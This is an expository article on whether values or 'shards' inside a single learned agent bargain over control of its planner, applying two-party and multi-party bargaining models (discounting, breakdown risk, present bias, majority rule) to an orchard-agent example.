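# Patience as bargaining power among the values inside one agent

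## Background: several values, one planner

In bargaining theory, patience is a source of power. When two parties have to agree on how to divide something and both lose by waiting, the one that loses less can usually hold out for the larger share. Economists developed such models for cases like a firm and its workers dividing a profit. Some researchers who study artificial intelligence and human motivation similarly describe a single agent as a group of values that favor different decisions. If those values bargain with one another, the ones that give most weight to the distant future might gain most of the control over what the agent does.

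Suppose an agent has learned to run an orchard. One of its values favours healthy trees years from now, and another favours fruit this season. The agent has a single planner, the process that turns these competing values into a plan. Time spent pruning can't be spent picking, and hard pruning also reduces this year's crop, so no plan serves both values fully. According to the patience thesis, the plan depends on how strong each value is and also on how much each value loses while the planner has no settled plan. The fruit value loses a lot during a delay because fruit rots, while the tree value loses little and might therefore get the better deal.

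Treating a value as a party to a deal is a modelling choice. A part of an agent that is modelled as having its own goals is usually called a "subagent", and much of the dispute is about whether anything inside a trained system should be called one.

### Shards and their bids

Much of the vocabulary for values inside a learned agent comes from shard theory, a research programme that Quintin Pope and Alex Turner started. David Udell's *Shard Theory*, an early overview, describes the programme's aim as explaining how a learner's reinforcement relates to the values it ends up with. A shard is a learned influence on decisions that becomes active in certain contexts. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a short notice from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, gives an example of how one forms. When a person sees a friend smile, the brain's reward circuitry responds, and the brain strengthens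 the thoughts that came before the reward, such as the decision to tell a joke. After enough of these episodes, the person has a lasting pull towards friendly company, which becomes active in similar situations.

In Pope and Turner's example, a baby tastes juice, the sugar triggers reward, and the baby acquires a "juice-shard" that becomes active when a familiar juice pouch is in sight. The shard then makes what shard theorists call a bid, which means it pushes the planner in whatever way has led to juice before. It does not move the baby's arm directly. If recalling a memory of drinking juice at the right moment has tended to produce plans that end in juice, reinforcement makes that memory more likely to come up again. A tactic that has never occurred has never been reinforced, so there is no special reason to expect the shard to use it.

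Which of an agent's values are active depends largely on context. *Towards sub-agent dynamics and conflict*, a post from the MATS research programme, describes Bob, who thinks of himself as both a vegan and a good family member. His vegan preference is active whenever he shops for food, while his family preference is inactive until he visits home. The two conflict when his family cooks chicken for Christmas dinner. The post ties a preference's power partly to its salience, meaning how regularly it comes up in the agent's thinking. The preference that loses at dinner may return as guilt, and Bob may then donate to an animal charity or take extra trouble to show gratitude.

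Shard theory does not specify what form a bid takes, how much weight each shard carries, or how the planner combines several bids into one action. *A framework and open questions for game theoretic shard modeling* criticizes the theory for having "no way of attaching numbers to its concepts" and sketches a way to begin. It imagines one shard that likes doughnuts and another that likes being thin. With a doughnut in the room, the doughnut shard has 10 units of bidding power and the other shard has 1. With a mirror in the room, the figures are reversed. A doughnut next door is worth 5 units. If there is one doughnut in the room and another next door, the units might add up to 15 or multiply to 50, and the post leaves the choice to experiment. Bidding power in this sketch depends only on what is in or near the room, not on how far ahead a shard's concerns reach.

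A second gap, which matters more for bargaining, is that shards by default do no planning or search of their own. They carry out strategies that reinforcement has built up, and some are little more than reflexes. A party in a bargaining model compares the current offer with what it could expect by refusing, so it has to forecast the other party's next move and judge how much it would lose by waiting. A juice-shard that only brings up memories of juice does none of this. Reinforcement might still build habits that look like the outcome of bargaining even though no shard ever looked ahead, but this would need a separate argument.

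Some shard theorists expect more capable shards. The Alignment Forum's topic page, *Shard Theory*, suggests that large neural networks can contain shards sophisticated enough to be modelled as playing negotiation games with each other, and that this might explain akrasia, the failure to do what one judges best. Others expect shards that make plans to win control from those that do not. In *ricraz's Shortform*, the researcher Richard Ngo complains that advocates of shards neglect the most interesting question about them, which is how rational agents emerge from collections of shards. The patience thesis depends on at least a partial answer to that question, since it applies most directly to shards that have already become something like rational agents.

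### What the values would bargain over

A bargaining problem consists of a set of possible agreements, each of which gives every party some payoff, and a disagreement payoff, which is what each party gets while there is no agreement. The parties have something to bargain about only if at least one agreement is better for both of them than disagreement.

The values inside an agent divide control over its plans. The long-run value's share is *x* and the short-run value's share is 1 − *x*, where *x* is between 0 and 1. Control could be shared in several ways. The values could take turns, so that a share of 0.7 means seven planning sessions in ten. They could draw lots before each decision. Or the planner could score every plan by both values, weighted by their shares.

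These arrangements can lead to different behaviour, as a piece of recent mathematics makes plain. Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, model each subagent as a probability distribution over outcomes, with high probability on the outcomes it favours. They compare two ways to merge such distributions. Linear pooling takes the weighted average of the probabilities, which amounts to choosing one subagent by lot and letting it decide. Logarithmic pooling multiplies the probabilities together, each raised to the power of its weight, and rescales the results so that they sum to one:

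P(o) = (1/Z) · P₁(o)^β₁ · P₂(o)^β₂, with β₁ + β₂ = 1.

Here *o* is an outcome, the βs are the weights, and Z is the rescaling constant. Suppose the orchard agent can prune, water or pick. The long-run value gives them probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the short-run value gives 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7. With equal weights, the lottery produces 40% pruning, 20% watering and 40% picking. The logarithmic pool produces about 36%, 27% and 36%, because it favours the option that neither value rates very low. If the long-run value's weight rises to 0.9, the pool shifts to about 64% pruning, 22% watering and 14% picking. Such a weight is a natural candidate for a "share of control".

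Lee and colleagues also ask when merging benefits every member. They measure a subagent's welfare by the logarithm of the probability it gives to an outcome, and they compare its expected welfare under the pool with that under its own distribution. With only two possible outcomes, no choice of weights benefits one of two differing subagents without harming the other. With three or more outcomes, some, but not all, collections of subagents have logarithmic pools that benefit every member. This test is harder than the one a bargain has to pass, because a subagent's own distribution describes what would happen if it ran the agent alone. A bargain only has to improve on the disagreement payoff, which is what each subagent gets without an agreement. That may be far worse than sole control, so two values can have good reason to strike a deal even when each would rather run the agent alone.

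The disagreement payoff inside an agent is hard to determine. An orchard agent with no settled plan still acts, probably from some habit. If the habit is to pick whatever is ripe, the short-run value is served quite well without any deal.

Time enters through discounting. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare start from the everyday observation that people generally value a dollar today above a dollar tomorrow. A discount factor turns this into a number between 0 and 1: it is what a payoff one round later is worth now, as a fraction of the same payoff at once. A factor close to 1 means patience. The running example gives the long-run value a factor of 0.99 per round and the short-run value a factor of 0.90. For simplicity it sets both disagreement payoffs at zero and lets each value's payoff equal its share of control. If the two values agree after *t* rounds of delay, the deal is worth

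0.99^t · x to the long-run value and 0.90^t · (1 − x) to the short-run value.

Each round of delay reduces the worth of the long-run value's share by 1% and the short-run value's by 10%. After ten rounds, the long-run value's share keeps about 90% of its original worth, and the short-run value's keeps about 35%. The long-run value's share takes about 69 rounds to lose half its worth, while the short-run value's takes under seven.

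The outcome then depends on how long a round lasts. A round of one month suits the orchard, where the short-run value's horizon is about a season and the long-run value's is several years. But a planner inside a computer or a brain may go through a round of competing bids in a second or less. If the values keep the same horizons in calendar time but a round lasts one second, the short-run value loses about four parts in a hundred million per round, and the long-run value about a tenth of that. The ratio between the two losses is the same, but it is much less obvious that such a small difference would have any effect, or that a learning process would ever detect it.

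### Three meanings of patience

In the thesis, patience means how steeply a value discounts future outcomes. Two other things are also called patience and are easy to confuse with it.

One of them is a setting in the training algorithm. Reinforcement learning usually adds up rewards over time with a discount factor, written γ (gamma), so that a reward *k* steps later counts for γ^k of its face value. The doughnut framework proposes a training environment in which eating a doughnut earns +1 immediately and −10 several steps later. If the delay is five steps and γ is 0.9, the penalty counts as −5.9 and eating has a total score of about −4.9, so training discourages it. If γ is 0.5, the penalty shrinks to −0.3 and the total is about +0.7, so training encourages it. γ therefore influences which shards form and how strong they become, but it does not determine how steeply a finished shard discounts.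 Shard theorists hold that learned values generally attach to things in the learner's picture of the world, such as juice or friends, and not to reward itself. A single training run with a single γ could leave an agent with values that look very different distances ahead. A shard that is close to a reflex may have no discount factor.

The other is willingness to keep deliberating. An agent may think for a second or an hour before it acts, and this has no fixed connection with how far into the future its values extend. Concern for one's health in thirty years can require a quick decision, such as jumping out of the way of a car, while choosing a dessert can take a whole evening. The two kinds of patience are easy to confuse because bargaining takes time, and a party that discounts gently loses less when it drags on. But that party's willingness to wait depends on the rest of the situation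 as well as on its discounting. A value with steep discounting might hold out just as long if the agent's default habits happened to serve it.

### The standing of the thesis

The patience thesis combines established economic theory with informal claims about learned values. The economic theory rests mainly on models in which two parties take turns making offers, and in these models an exact formula links discount factors to shares. The claims about learned values are much less secure. *Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims* argues that shard theory does not yet make enough concrete, formal predictions to count as a theory of how values form in reinforcement learners. No published work appears to have derived how shards with different discount factors would divide control through bargaining.

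In Ngo's *Coalitional agency*, goals are subagents that understand their situation and pursue their own interests, and bargaining shapes how an agent's goals develop. A goal can gain influence by locking in a position early, and outside incentives can increase or reduce its bargaining power. Ngo calls the picture speculative, finds it less plausible for low-level subagents than for ones that correspond to broad worldviews, and lists a proper account of bargaining among the next steps. Lee and colleagues supply much more mathematics, but they take the weights as given and analyse the agent at a single moment, so one subagent cannot outwait another.

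The closest derivation is Henkel (2021), which models a person as two selves that get the same satisfaction from any given moment but value the future differently. If they fail to agree, they fight a Tullock contest, a standard model in which each side exerts effort to raise its chance of winning, and the winner chooses the action. The expected result of this contest serves as the disagreement point, and the selves negotiate to the Nash bargaining solution, the agreement that maximises the product of their gains over disagreement. Henkel shows that such a person would display several well-documented departures from textbook rationality, including impatience that diminishes as delays grow longer. Patience matters in this model because it determines what each self wants and would fight for. A self that refuses to agree has to fight the contest and loses what the deal would have added. But the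 Nash solution has no rounds of offers, so neither self can reject an offer and wait for a better one, and the losses from delay, on which the patience thesis depends, play no part in the negotiation.

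## Two-party theory: why cheap waiting earns a larger share

*Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (Rubinstein, 1982) set out the standard model of bargaining in rounds. Two players must divide a pie of size 1. One proposes a division, and the other accepts or refuses. After a refusal, one round passes and the player who refused makes the next proposal. Economists call this procedure alternating offers. There is no last round, neither player is bound by a refused offer, and players who never agree get nothing.

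For years, economists expected the division to depend on a vague "bargaining ability", because threats could support many different divisions (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989, *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*). Suppose the long-run value could bind itself to refuse anything below 40% of the control. The short-run value could then do no better than take the other 60%, and the same reasoning works for 10% or 90%. Rubinstein narrowed the possible divisions by counting only threats that a party would want to carry out when the moment came. A pair of strategies that passes this test after every possible sequence of offers is a "subgame-perfect equilibrium". Rubinstein derived the division from the parties' attitudes to delay, whereas the Nash solution, which Henkel's model of two selves uses, originally derived it from their attitudes to risk.

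### Bargaining with a deadline

The lecture notes *ECO2030* (Osborne 2018) start with games that have a last round and build up to the result. With a single offer, the proposer takes the whole pie, because the responder's only alternative is nothing. With two possible offers, the second player would take everything in the final round, so the first player has to offer the second player as much as getting the whole pie one round later is worth to them now.

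In the running example, the long-run value is in a weak position if it makes the first offer and the short-run value makes the second and last. The short-run value can get full control by waiting one round, which is worth 0.90 to it now, so the long-run value has to offer 90% and keeps 10%. If the long-run value also makes a third and final offer, it ends with about 99%.

When a known deadline is close, whoever makes the last offer has most of the power, and patience matters little. This effect weakens slowly as the deadline gets further away. When the short-run value makes the last offer, the long-run value gets 40% with ten possible offers and 63% with twenty. An orchard agent that has to settle its plan within a few rounds is closer to the deadline case than to Rubinstein's.

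### Two indifference conditions

Without a deadline, there is no final round to reason back from. But the possible future rounds are the same each time the long-run value proposes, so it makes sense to look for an equilibrium in which each value always makes the same proposal. Let *x* be the long-run value's share when it proposes, and *y* its share when the short-run value proposes. Let *d*₁ and *d*₂ be the discount factors of the long-run and short-run values, respectively.

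A proposer has no reason to offer more than the other side needs, so each offer leaves the responder indifferent between accepting and refusing. If the short-run value refuses, it proposes in the next round and keeps 1 − y, which is worth d₂(1 − y) now. If the long-run value refuses, it keeps *x* in the next round, which is worth d₁x now. This gives two conditions:

1 − x = d₂(1 − y)

y = d₁x

Substituting the second into the first gives 1 − x = d₂ − d₁d₂x, and therefore

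x = (1 − d₂) / (1 − d₁d₂).

With discount factors of 0.99 for the long-run value and 0.90 for the short-run value, the long-run value's share when it proposes first is *x* = 0.10/0.109, or about 92%. If the short-run value proposes first, the long-run value gets *y* = 0.99*x*, or about 91%.

In equilibrium, a round of delay takes the same amount from both parties. When the long-run value proposes, the short-run value gets 8.3%. By refusing, it could get 9.2% one round later, but the delay would reduce what that share is worth by a tenth, or about 0.9 percentage points. When the short-run value proposes, the long-run value gets 90.8%. It could get 91.7% one round later, but the delay would reduce what that share is worth by a hundredth, which is also about 0.9 points. The long-run value loses a smaller fraction per round, but of a larger share. If the shares were equal, delay would take about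 ten times as much from the short-run value, and the long-run value could safely ask for more.

Every equilibrium gives the same division. Binmore and colleagues' survey includes a short proof of this, due to Avner Shaked and John Sutton. Let *M* be the largest share the long-run value could get in any equilibrium when it proposes. When it responds, it never has reason to hold out for more than 0.99*M*, so the short-run value can always secure at least 1 − 0.99*M* as proposer. One round earlier, the short-run value will therefore refuse any share below 0.90(1 − 0.99*M*). This means *M* is at most 0.10 + 0.891*M*, so *M* is at most 91.7%. The same argument applied to the smallest equilibrium share shows that it is at least 91.7%, so only one division is possible.

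In this equilibrium, the responder accepts the first offer. The more patient party gets a larger share because it can threaten to wait, though it never has to carry out the threat. If the values in an agent were in such an equilibrium, an observer would see a settled division of control and no haggling.

Proposing first also earns a larger share. If both parties have the same factor *d*, the first proposer gets 1/(1 + d) and the other gets d/(1 + d), or about 53% and 47% when *d* is 0.90. The difference shrinks as both become more patient.

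Bargaining power here depends on how much each side loses by waiting, whatever the source of the loss. Muthoo (2000), in *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory*, gives the example of a union and a firm. A large strike fund reduces the union's losses in a long dispute, and a large stock of finished goods reduces the firm's. Each improves its owner's bargaining position without changing anyone's preferences. If the orchard had a cold store, the fruit value would lose less by waiting and could get a better deal from the tree value.

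### Very short rounds

If a round lasts a second instead of a month, the formula, perhaps surprisingly, gives almost the same result. Let *r*₁ and *r*₂ be the discount rates, the speeds at which payoffs lose value with delay. As rounds become very short, *x* and *y* come together, and the condition that delay costs both parties the same becomes r₁x = r₂(1 − x). Hence

x = r₂ / (r₁ + r₂).

In the running example, the rates are about 0.010 and 0.105 per month, and the long-run value gets about 91% whichever side proposes first. The split depends only on the ratio of the rates. Shortening the round does not change that ratio, so fast deliberation does not by itself remove the advantage of patience.

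This conclusion assumes that the parties can respond to very small differences and can divide the pie as finely as they like. Binmore and colleagues consider two players who can split a dollar only into whole cents and share the same discount factor, above 0.99. Any division can then be an equilibrium. Suppose the players are used to some division, and one of them is offered a cent less than the usual share. Accepting costs that player a cent. Refusing costs less than 1% of a share that is at most a dollar, so less than a cent. The player therefore refuses, and the usual division persists, whatever it is.

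With one-second rounds, the same thing would happen inside the orchard agent if the smallest possible adjustment of control were larger than the short-run value's loss per round, about four parts in a hundred million. The smallest adjustment would certainly be larger than that if the values took turns controlling planning sessions. Binmore and colleagues don't think the problem is serious for human bargainers, because they expect people to distinguish shares more finely than degrees of patience, but no comparable judgement is available for a trained planner.

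The result also depends on how waiting reduces a party's payoff. Discounting takes a fraction of whatever a party will eventually get. Rubinstein also examined players who instead lose a fixed amount each round, *c*₁ for one and *c*₂ for the other. The two conditions then become x = y + c₂ and y = x − c₁, and both can hold only if the two amounts are equal. If the long-run value loses even slightly less per round, every two rounds of reasoning add the difference to its share, until it gets the whole pie when it proposes first.

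If each round of waiting has a fixed cost, and that cost is 10% higher for the short-run value than for the long-run value, the long-run value takes everything or nearly everything. If the two values instead have discount rates in the same proportion, and rounds are very short, the long-run value gets about 52%. The results differ because under discounting a party loses more by waiting as its share grows, which limits how much it can demand, while a fixed cost stays the same whatever the share. If the two fixed costs are equal and small, many equilibria exist, and some involve refused offers and delay.

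### The risk that bargaining ends

So far, delay has been the only penalty for refusing an offer. *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) distinguishes delay from another reason to settle, the risk that negotiations break down for good. Muthoo's examples of breakdown include a rival firm inventing something that makes the disputed technology worthless, and an honest policeman walking in while a corrupt one is haggling over a bribe. In an agent, a breakdown might mean that the planner has to act before the values have agreed and that the opportunity is then gone.

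Let *p* be the chance of breakdown after each refusal, and suppose that breakdown leaves both values with nothing. A share offered next round must then be discounted for both the delay and the risk, so (1 − *p*)*d* replaces *d* in the formula. With a 25% risk, the factor of 0.99 becomes 0.7425 and the factor of 0.90 becomes 0.675. The two values are now much more alike, because the risk gives both the same strong reason to settle at once.

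| Chance of breakdown after each refusal | Long-run value's share if it proposes first | Long-run value's share if it proposes second |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 92% | 91% |
| 1% | 86% | 84% |
| 5% | 74% | 70% |
| 10% | 68% | 61% |
| 25% | 65% | 48% |

The gap between the columns widens because a responder who faces a serious risk will accept a poorer offer. At a 25% risk, if neither party discounted, the first proposer would get 57% and the other party 43%. Patience adds about eight points to the long-run value's share if that value proposes first and about five if it proposes second.

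Breakdown risk also changes the conclusion about short rounds. If *h* is the risk per unit of time, the long-run value's share in the limit of short rounds is

x = (h + r₂) / (2h + r₁ + r₂).

The earlier result holds when *h* is small compared with the discount rates, but the share tends to a half when *h* is large compared with them. If the risk of breakdown comes with the passing of time, shortening the rounds reduces the risk and the discounting together, so patience still affects the share as much as before. If the risk comes with each refusal, shortening the rounds reduces only the discounting. With one-second rounds and a breakdown risk of one in a million per refusal, the long-run value's share falls to about 51%. In an agent that plans quickly, a risk too small to notice could therefore cancel nearly all of the advantage of patience.

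If refusing an offer can end the bargaining, attitudes to risk also matter. A party that refuses might get a slightly better share or might get nothing. A risk-averse party accepts less to avoid this gamble, which is why Muthoo counts risk aversion as a bargaining weakness. Attitudes to risk don't matter in the pure waiting game because nothing in it is left to chance.

Suppose neither value discounts, breakdown leaves both with nothing, and the risk of breakdown in each round is tiny. If both values are risk-neutral, they split control equally. If the short-run value's satisfaction instead grows with the square root of its share, the agreement maximises x·√(1 − x), where x is the long-run value's share, and the long-run value gets two thirds. If the long-run value is the cautious one, it gets one third. Patience and boldness are separate properties. A value that looks decades ahead might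 well be the more cautious of the two, since it could regard the loss of the orchard as a catastrophe.

### What each value gets without a deal

Suppose the disagreement payoffs are not zero. Without a deal, habit gives the short-run value 60% of control and the long-run value 20%, and the remaining 20% is wasted, perhaps because the agent dithers. How much this split helps the short-run value depends on when the habit takes over.

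The habit may operate during the bargaining itself. Muthoo calls such a payoff an inside option, and his example is a married couple who stay together without much cooperation while they argue. Each round of delay then costs a party only the discounted difference between its share under a deal and what it is already getting. The two indifference conditions still hold, but for gains above the disagreement payoffs. If these payoffs are *q*₁ and *q*₂, the long-run value gets

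q₁ + (1 − q₁ − q₂) · (1 − d₂) / (1 − d₁d₂).

In the example, the long-run value gets 20% plus about 92% of the 20% that a deal adds, or 38%. The short-run value gets about 62%, although it is much less patient. Equal patience would have given the long-run value about 30%, so its greater patience adds eight points. But no degree of patience could raise its share above 40%, because patience affects only how the two divide what a deal adds. The short-run value also loses little by waiting, since it stands to gain less than two points from a deal and one more round of delay reduces that gain by a tenth.

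Alternatively, both values may get nothing while they bargain, and the habit may take over only if bargaining breaks down. Muthoo illustrates this with a house sale. A seller values her house at £50,000 and a buyer values it at £70,000, so together they would gain £20,000 from a sale. If the housing market picks up before they agree, the deal falls through, but the seller makes £3,000 elsewhere and the buyer £7,000. In effect they are bargaining over the remaining £10,000, and any price they agree on lies between £53,000 and £63,000.

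Discounting makes these fallback payoffs worth less, especially to the impatient party, because they arrive at an uncertain later date. With a 5% risk of breakdown after each refusal, the orchard agent's long-run value would get about 65% of control if it proposed first and 62% if it proposed second. The same habit that held its share to 38% when the habit operated during the bargaining now reduces that share much less.

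A third possibility is that a party can choose to leave and take what it can get elsewhere, which economists call an outside option. As Osborne explains, an outside option changes the deal only if it is worth more than the party would have got by bargaining. Without one, the short-run value gets about 8% when it responds to an offer. An option worth 5% changes nothing, because a threat to give up 8% for 5% is not believable. An option worth 30% forces the long-run value to offer exactly 30%. The party with the better option gets no share of the gain from staying, so an option worth 60% brings it 60% and leaves the long-run value with about 40%. If both parties can do better by leaving, they make no deal.

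A breakdown payoff has no such threshold. A breakdown can happen by chance at any time, so even a small improvement in what a party would then receive makes refusing an offer less risky and raises that party's share a little. Whether a fallback is a breakdown payoff can therefore determine whether it affects the shares.

These rules depend on details of the procedure. In the standard model, a party can leave only after refusing an offer, so the other side always has a last chance to keep it from leaving. If a party can instead leave when the other side refuses its offer, it can present that offer as final. The threat to leave is then credible in some equilibria but not in others, and the division is no longer unique. Binmore and colleagues find it worrying that the game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten reached strikingly different conclusions about outside options with a somewhat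 different model.

Discount factors might also fail to determine how two values divide control if the values can influence what happens while they disagree. In *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model*, Busch and Wen (1995) let the players' payoffs in each round without agreement depend on a separate game between them, and they find that this can produce several equilibria. Two values that affect the agent's habits while competing for its planner would be in this kind of situation.

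### Present bias

Under steady discounting, each round of delay reduces a payoff's value by the same proportion. With present bias, immediate payoffs carry extra weight, so a delay that starts now reduces value more than an equal delay that starts later. In the most common model, a payoff *t* rounds away has a weight of β·d^t, where β is below 1, while an immediate payoff keeps its full weight. A party with *d* = 0.99 and β = 0.7 is very patient about future delays, valuing a payoff in eleven rounds at 99% of the same payoff in ten. But it values a payoff in one round at only 69% of the same payoff now.

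*Time Preferences and Bargaining* (Schweighofer-Kodritsch, 2017) shows that the second of these two kinds of patience counts in bargaining. The responder chooses between a share now and a larger share one round later, so the decisive delay is always the one that starts immediately. The formula therefore uses β*d* instead of *d*, here 0.693 instead of 0.99. Against a steady short-run value with a factor of 0.90, the biased long-run value gets about 27% if it proposes first and 18% if it proposes second.

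Even a mild present bias sharply reduces the long-run value's share. With β at 0.95, it gets 65% when it proposes first, compared with 92% without the bias. With β at about 0.91, the two values are equally strong. Present bias in the short-run value weakens that value further. If the short-run value has a long-run discount factor of 0.90 and a β of 0.7, an unbiased long-run value gets about 98% when it proposes first.

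The proof assumes that the parties know each other's preferences and correctly predict how their own will change. It also makes ordinary assumptions about how much the parties value larger shares. As in Rubinstein's result, there is then only one equilibrium, and the parties agree at once. This holds for any form of the bias, as long as no later round of delay hurts a party more than the first.

Short rounds can greatly weaken a present-biased party, though they do not harm a steady discounter. As rounds get shorter, the ordinary discounting in each one shrinks towards zero, but the penalty β remains in full if only a payoff at this very instant counts as immediate. Any present bias then leaves the biased party with a share close to zero against a steady discounter. By this reckoning, a long-run value with a β of 0.99 would have practically no control if rounds lasted one second.

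The effect of present bias depends on when the benefits of a deal arrive. If they arrive after a lag longer than the period that counts as "the present", the factor β applies equally to agreeing now and agreeing next round, so it cancels out and only long-run patience matters. Schweighofer-Kodritsch's example is a union leader who cares about the esteem of the members. Present bias weakens the leader's position if the members watch the bargaining, because the esteem then comes at the moment of agreement, but it has no effect if the talks are private and the esteem comes later. The orchard agent's tree value may also receive its benefits late, since pruning trees today helps only years from now. If so, it would keep its 91 or 92% even with a strong present bias, unless the agreement also rewarded it immediately in some way.

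Delay and multiple equilibria return when a party minds a later round of delay more than the first. Schweighofer-Kodritsch calls this a near-future bias. *On Time-Inconsistency in Bargaining* (Kodritsch 2012), an earlier version of the same work, gives an extreme example of how this bias can overturn a strong bargaining position. Two players, Od and Eve, split a dollar, and Od proposes first. Od discounts steadily, by a factor of about 0.91 per round. Eve barely minds a delay of one round (a factor of 0.99), but a payoff two or more rounds away is worth nothing to her. If each always made the same offer, Eve would get 90 cents.

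There is another equilibrium in which Od demands the whole dollar and Eve agrees. It rests on what would happen if she refused:

- In the second round Eve would demand the whole dollar and Od would refuse. In the third round they would settle on the usual split, with 90 cents for her.
- If she asked for less in the second round, Od would expect to get the whole dollar in the third. He would therefore accept nothing below about 91 cents, which would leave her with 9.
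- In the second round, 90 cents is only one round away and worth about 89 cents to her, so she would make the extreme demand.
- In the first round, those 90 cents are two rounds away and worth nothing to her. She therefore has no reason to refuse even an offer of zero.

Eve would like her later self to compromise, but she knows it won't. Her later self will be happy to impose a delay, and the prospect of that delay is enough to leave her with nothing now.

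Much milder biases can also delay agreement when offers are frequent. In one of Schweighofer-Kodritsch's examples, both players have a discount factor of 0.999 per round, except that they discount one round in the near future by an extra tenth of a percent. Agreement can then take up to 404 rounds, during which both sides gradually improve their offers. With other settings, delay can destroy up to 99.8% of what there was to share. He doubts that this explains much delay among people, because there is better psychological evidence for present bias than for near-future bias.

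The same pattern can arise without any unusual taste for the near future. Kodritsch shows that it can arise when a party faces a risk of breakdown and does not weigh that risk in proportion to its size. It can also arise from ordinary present bias when "the present" has some length. Suppose everything within the next minute counts as immediate and a round takes one second. A payoff's value then drops sharply when delay pushes it past the end of the minute, about sixty rounds away. A party that is present-biased in clock time is therefore near-future-biased when time is counted in rounds, and the model no longer yields a single division of control.

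## Theory with three or more parties: when patience loses

A two-party deal needs both parties, so the patient one can hold it up. With three or more parties, a deal may need only some of them. The impatient parties can then agree without the patient one, and its willingness to wait may give them a reason to exclude it.

### The price of a vote

The standard model comes from a political science paper, Baron and Ferejohn's *Bargaining in Legislatures* (1989). In the model, each member of a legislature wants as much as possible for their own district. Each round, a randomly chosen member proposes how to divide a fixed sum, and everyone votes. If enough members vote in favour, the division takes effect and the bargaining ends. Otherwise, another round begins with a new random draw.

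Most work on this model looks for stationary equilibria, in which the parties follow the same rules for making and judging offers in every round, whatever happened earlier. A party then votes for any offer at least as good as what it expects if the proposal fails. *Legislative Bargaining with Heterogeneous Disagreement Values* (Miller, Montero and Vanberg, 2017) calls this expectation the price of the party's vote. A proposer finds the group of parties that can pass the proposal for the smallest total share, gives each of them just enough to win its vote, keeps the remainder and gives everyone else nothing.

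Suppose three parties all have a discount factor of 0.90 and a proposal needs two votes to pass. By symmetry, each expects a third of the pie before the proposer is chosen at random. A third of the pie one round later is worth 30% of the pie now, so the proposer gives 30% to one partner, keeps 70% and leaves the other party with nothing.

If one of the three parties were more patient, it would value the same expected future share more highly now, so a proposer would have to offer it more to win its vote. Proposers have to make that larger offer when every vote is necessary, but when they can choose whose vote to seek, they may prefer a party that will accept less.

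### One long-run value and two short-run values

The orchard agent now has a third value, which favours ready cash. Its discount factor is 0.90 per round, the same as the fruit value's, while the tree value's is still 0.99. Each value has an equal chance to propose, and all get nothing until they agree.

Start with unanimity. Let *yᵢ* be the share that value *i* expects before chance picks a proposer, and *dᵢ* its discount factor. The price of its vote is then dᵢyᵢ. Let *Z* be the sum of the three prices. A value gets its own price when another value proposes. When it proposes, it pays the other two prices and keeps the rest, which is its own price plus 1 − Z. On average, therefore,

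yᵢ = dᵢyᵢ + (1 − Z)/3, and so yᵢ = (1 − Z) / (3(1 − dᵢ)).

The expected shares are inversely proportional to 1 − dᵢ, the fraction each value loses per round. These fractions are 0.01, 0.10 and 0.10, so the shares are in the ratio 10:1:1. The tree value expects about 83% of control, and the other two expect about 8% each. Patience works here much as it does between two parties.

Now suppose two votes out of three are enough. The tree value does not demand so much for its vote that the fruit and cash values always choose each other. If they did, the tree value would get a share only when it proposed, so it would expect about 22%, and the other two would expect about 39% each. The tree value would then accept 21% in return for its vote, while the other two would each require 35%. The fruit value could therefore keep more by choosing the tree value.

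The fruit and cash values can't always choose the tree value either. If they did, the tree value would expect about 96% and demand nearly that much for its vote. Fruit and cash would each accept less than 2%, so each would do better to choose the other.

The remaining possibility is that all three votes have the same price. Proposers are then indifferent between partners and can mix their choices at whatever frequencies keep the prices equal. If the common price is *z*, the tree value expects z/0.99 and each of the others expects z/0.90. The shares must add up to one:

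z/0.99 + 2z/0.90 = 1, which gives z ≈ 0.309.

The tree value therefore expects about 31%, less than the 34% that each short-run value expects. Whoever proposes the split gives 31% to one partner and keeps 69%.

The frequencies follow from the tree value's expected share. It proposes a third of the time and keeps 69% when it does, which contributes 23 percentage points. The remaining 8 points must come from the 31% it gets as a partner, so another value has to choose it in about 27% of all rounds. The short-run values propose in two thirds of rounds. If they behave alike, each chooses the tree value about 40% of the time and the other short-run value about 60%, while the tree value chooses each of them half the time. One short-run value could also choose the tree value more often and the other less. *Veto players and equilibrium uniqueness in the Baron–Ferejohn model* (2016) includes a general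 proof that several sets of strategies can lead to the same expected shares.

With equal patience, the tree value would expect a third of the control under either rule. Its extra patience raises this share by 50 percentage points under unanimity and lowers it by only two under majority rule. So when the agent switches from unanimity to majority rule, the tree value loses most of its control, mainly because patience stops being an advantage and only slightly because it becomes a disadvantage.

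### How general the reversal is

Kawamori (2005), in *Players' Patience and Equilibrium Payoffs in the Baron-Ferejohn Model*, proved that the pattern holds for any number of parties under three conditions: the rule is not unanimity, the parties' chances to propose are similar, and all of them are patient enough. Each party's expected share is then

yᵢ = H / (n·dᵢ),

where *n* is the number of parties and *H* is the harmonic mean of their discount factors. A less patient party gets more, and a party that becomes slightly more patient gets less than before. Small differences in the chances to propose have no effect on the shares, because proposers choose a party less often as a partner if it proposes more often itself.

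An earlier theorem in Eraslan (2002), *Uniqueness of stationary equilibrium payoffs in the Baron-Ferejohn model*, appears to contradict this. It shows that if all parties are equally likely to propose, a party's payoff never falls as its discount factor rises. Miller and colleagues take this to be a result about continuation values, meaning the smallest share each party will accept in exchange for its vote. In the orchard example that minimum is the same for all three parties, which is consistent with the theorem on this reading, even though the tree value's expected share is smaller than the others'.

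Kawamori's condition that everyone is patient enough matters, because a very impatient party can end up with the smallest share. If two values have a discount factor of 0.5 and a third has 0.1, the third is in every coalition, but the others need to offer it only about 3% of the pie for its vote. Its expected share is 29%, compared with 35% for each of the others.

A good fallback can be a handicap for the same reason as patience. Miller and colleagues give an example with three equally likely proposers and a one-third chance of breakdown after each failed proposal. In a breakdown, one player gets half the pie and the other two get nothing. Under unanimity, the player with the fallback expects 67% and the others expect 17% each. Under majority rule, that player expects 25% and the others expect 37.5% each. Habits that serve the fruit value during a breakdown help it when it bargains with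 one other party. With three parties and majority rule, the same habits could mean the fruit value needs a larger share to agree, which would improve the tree value's chances.

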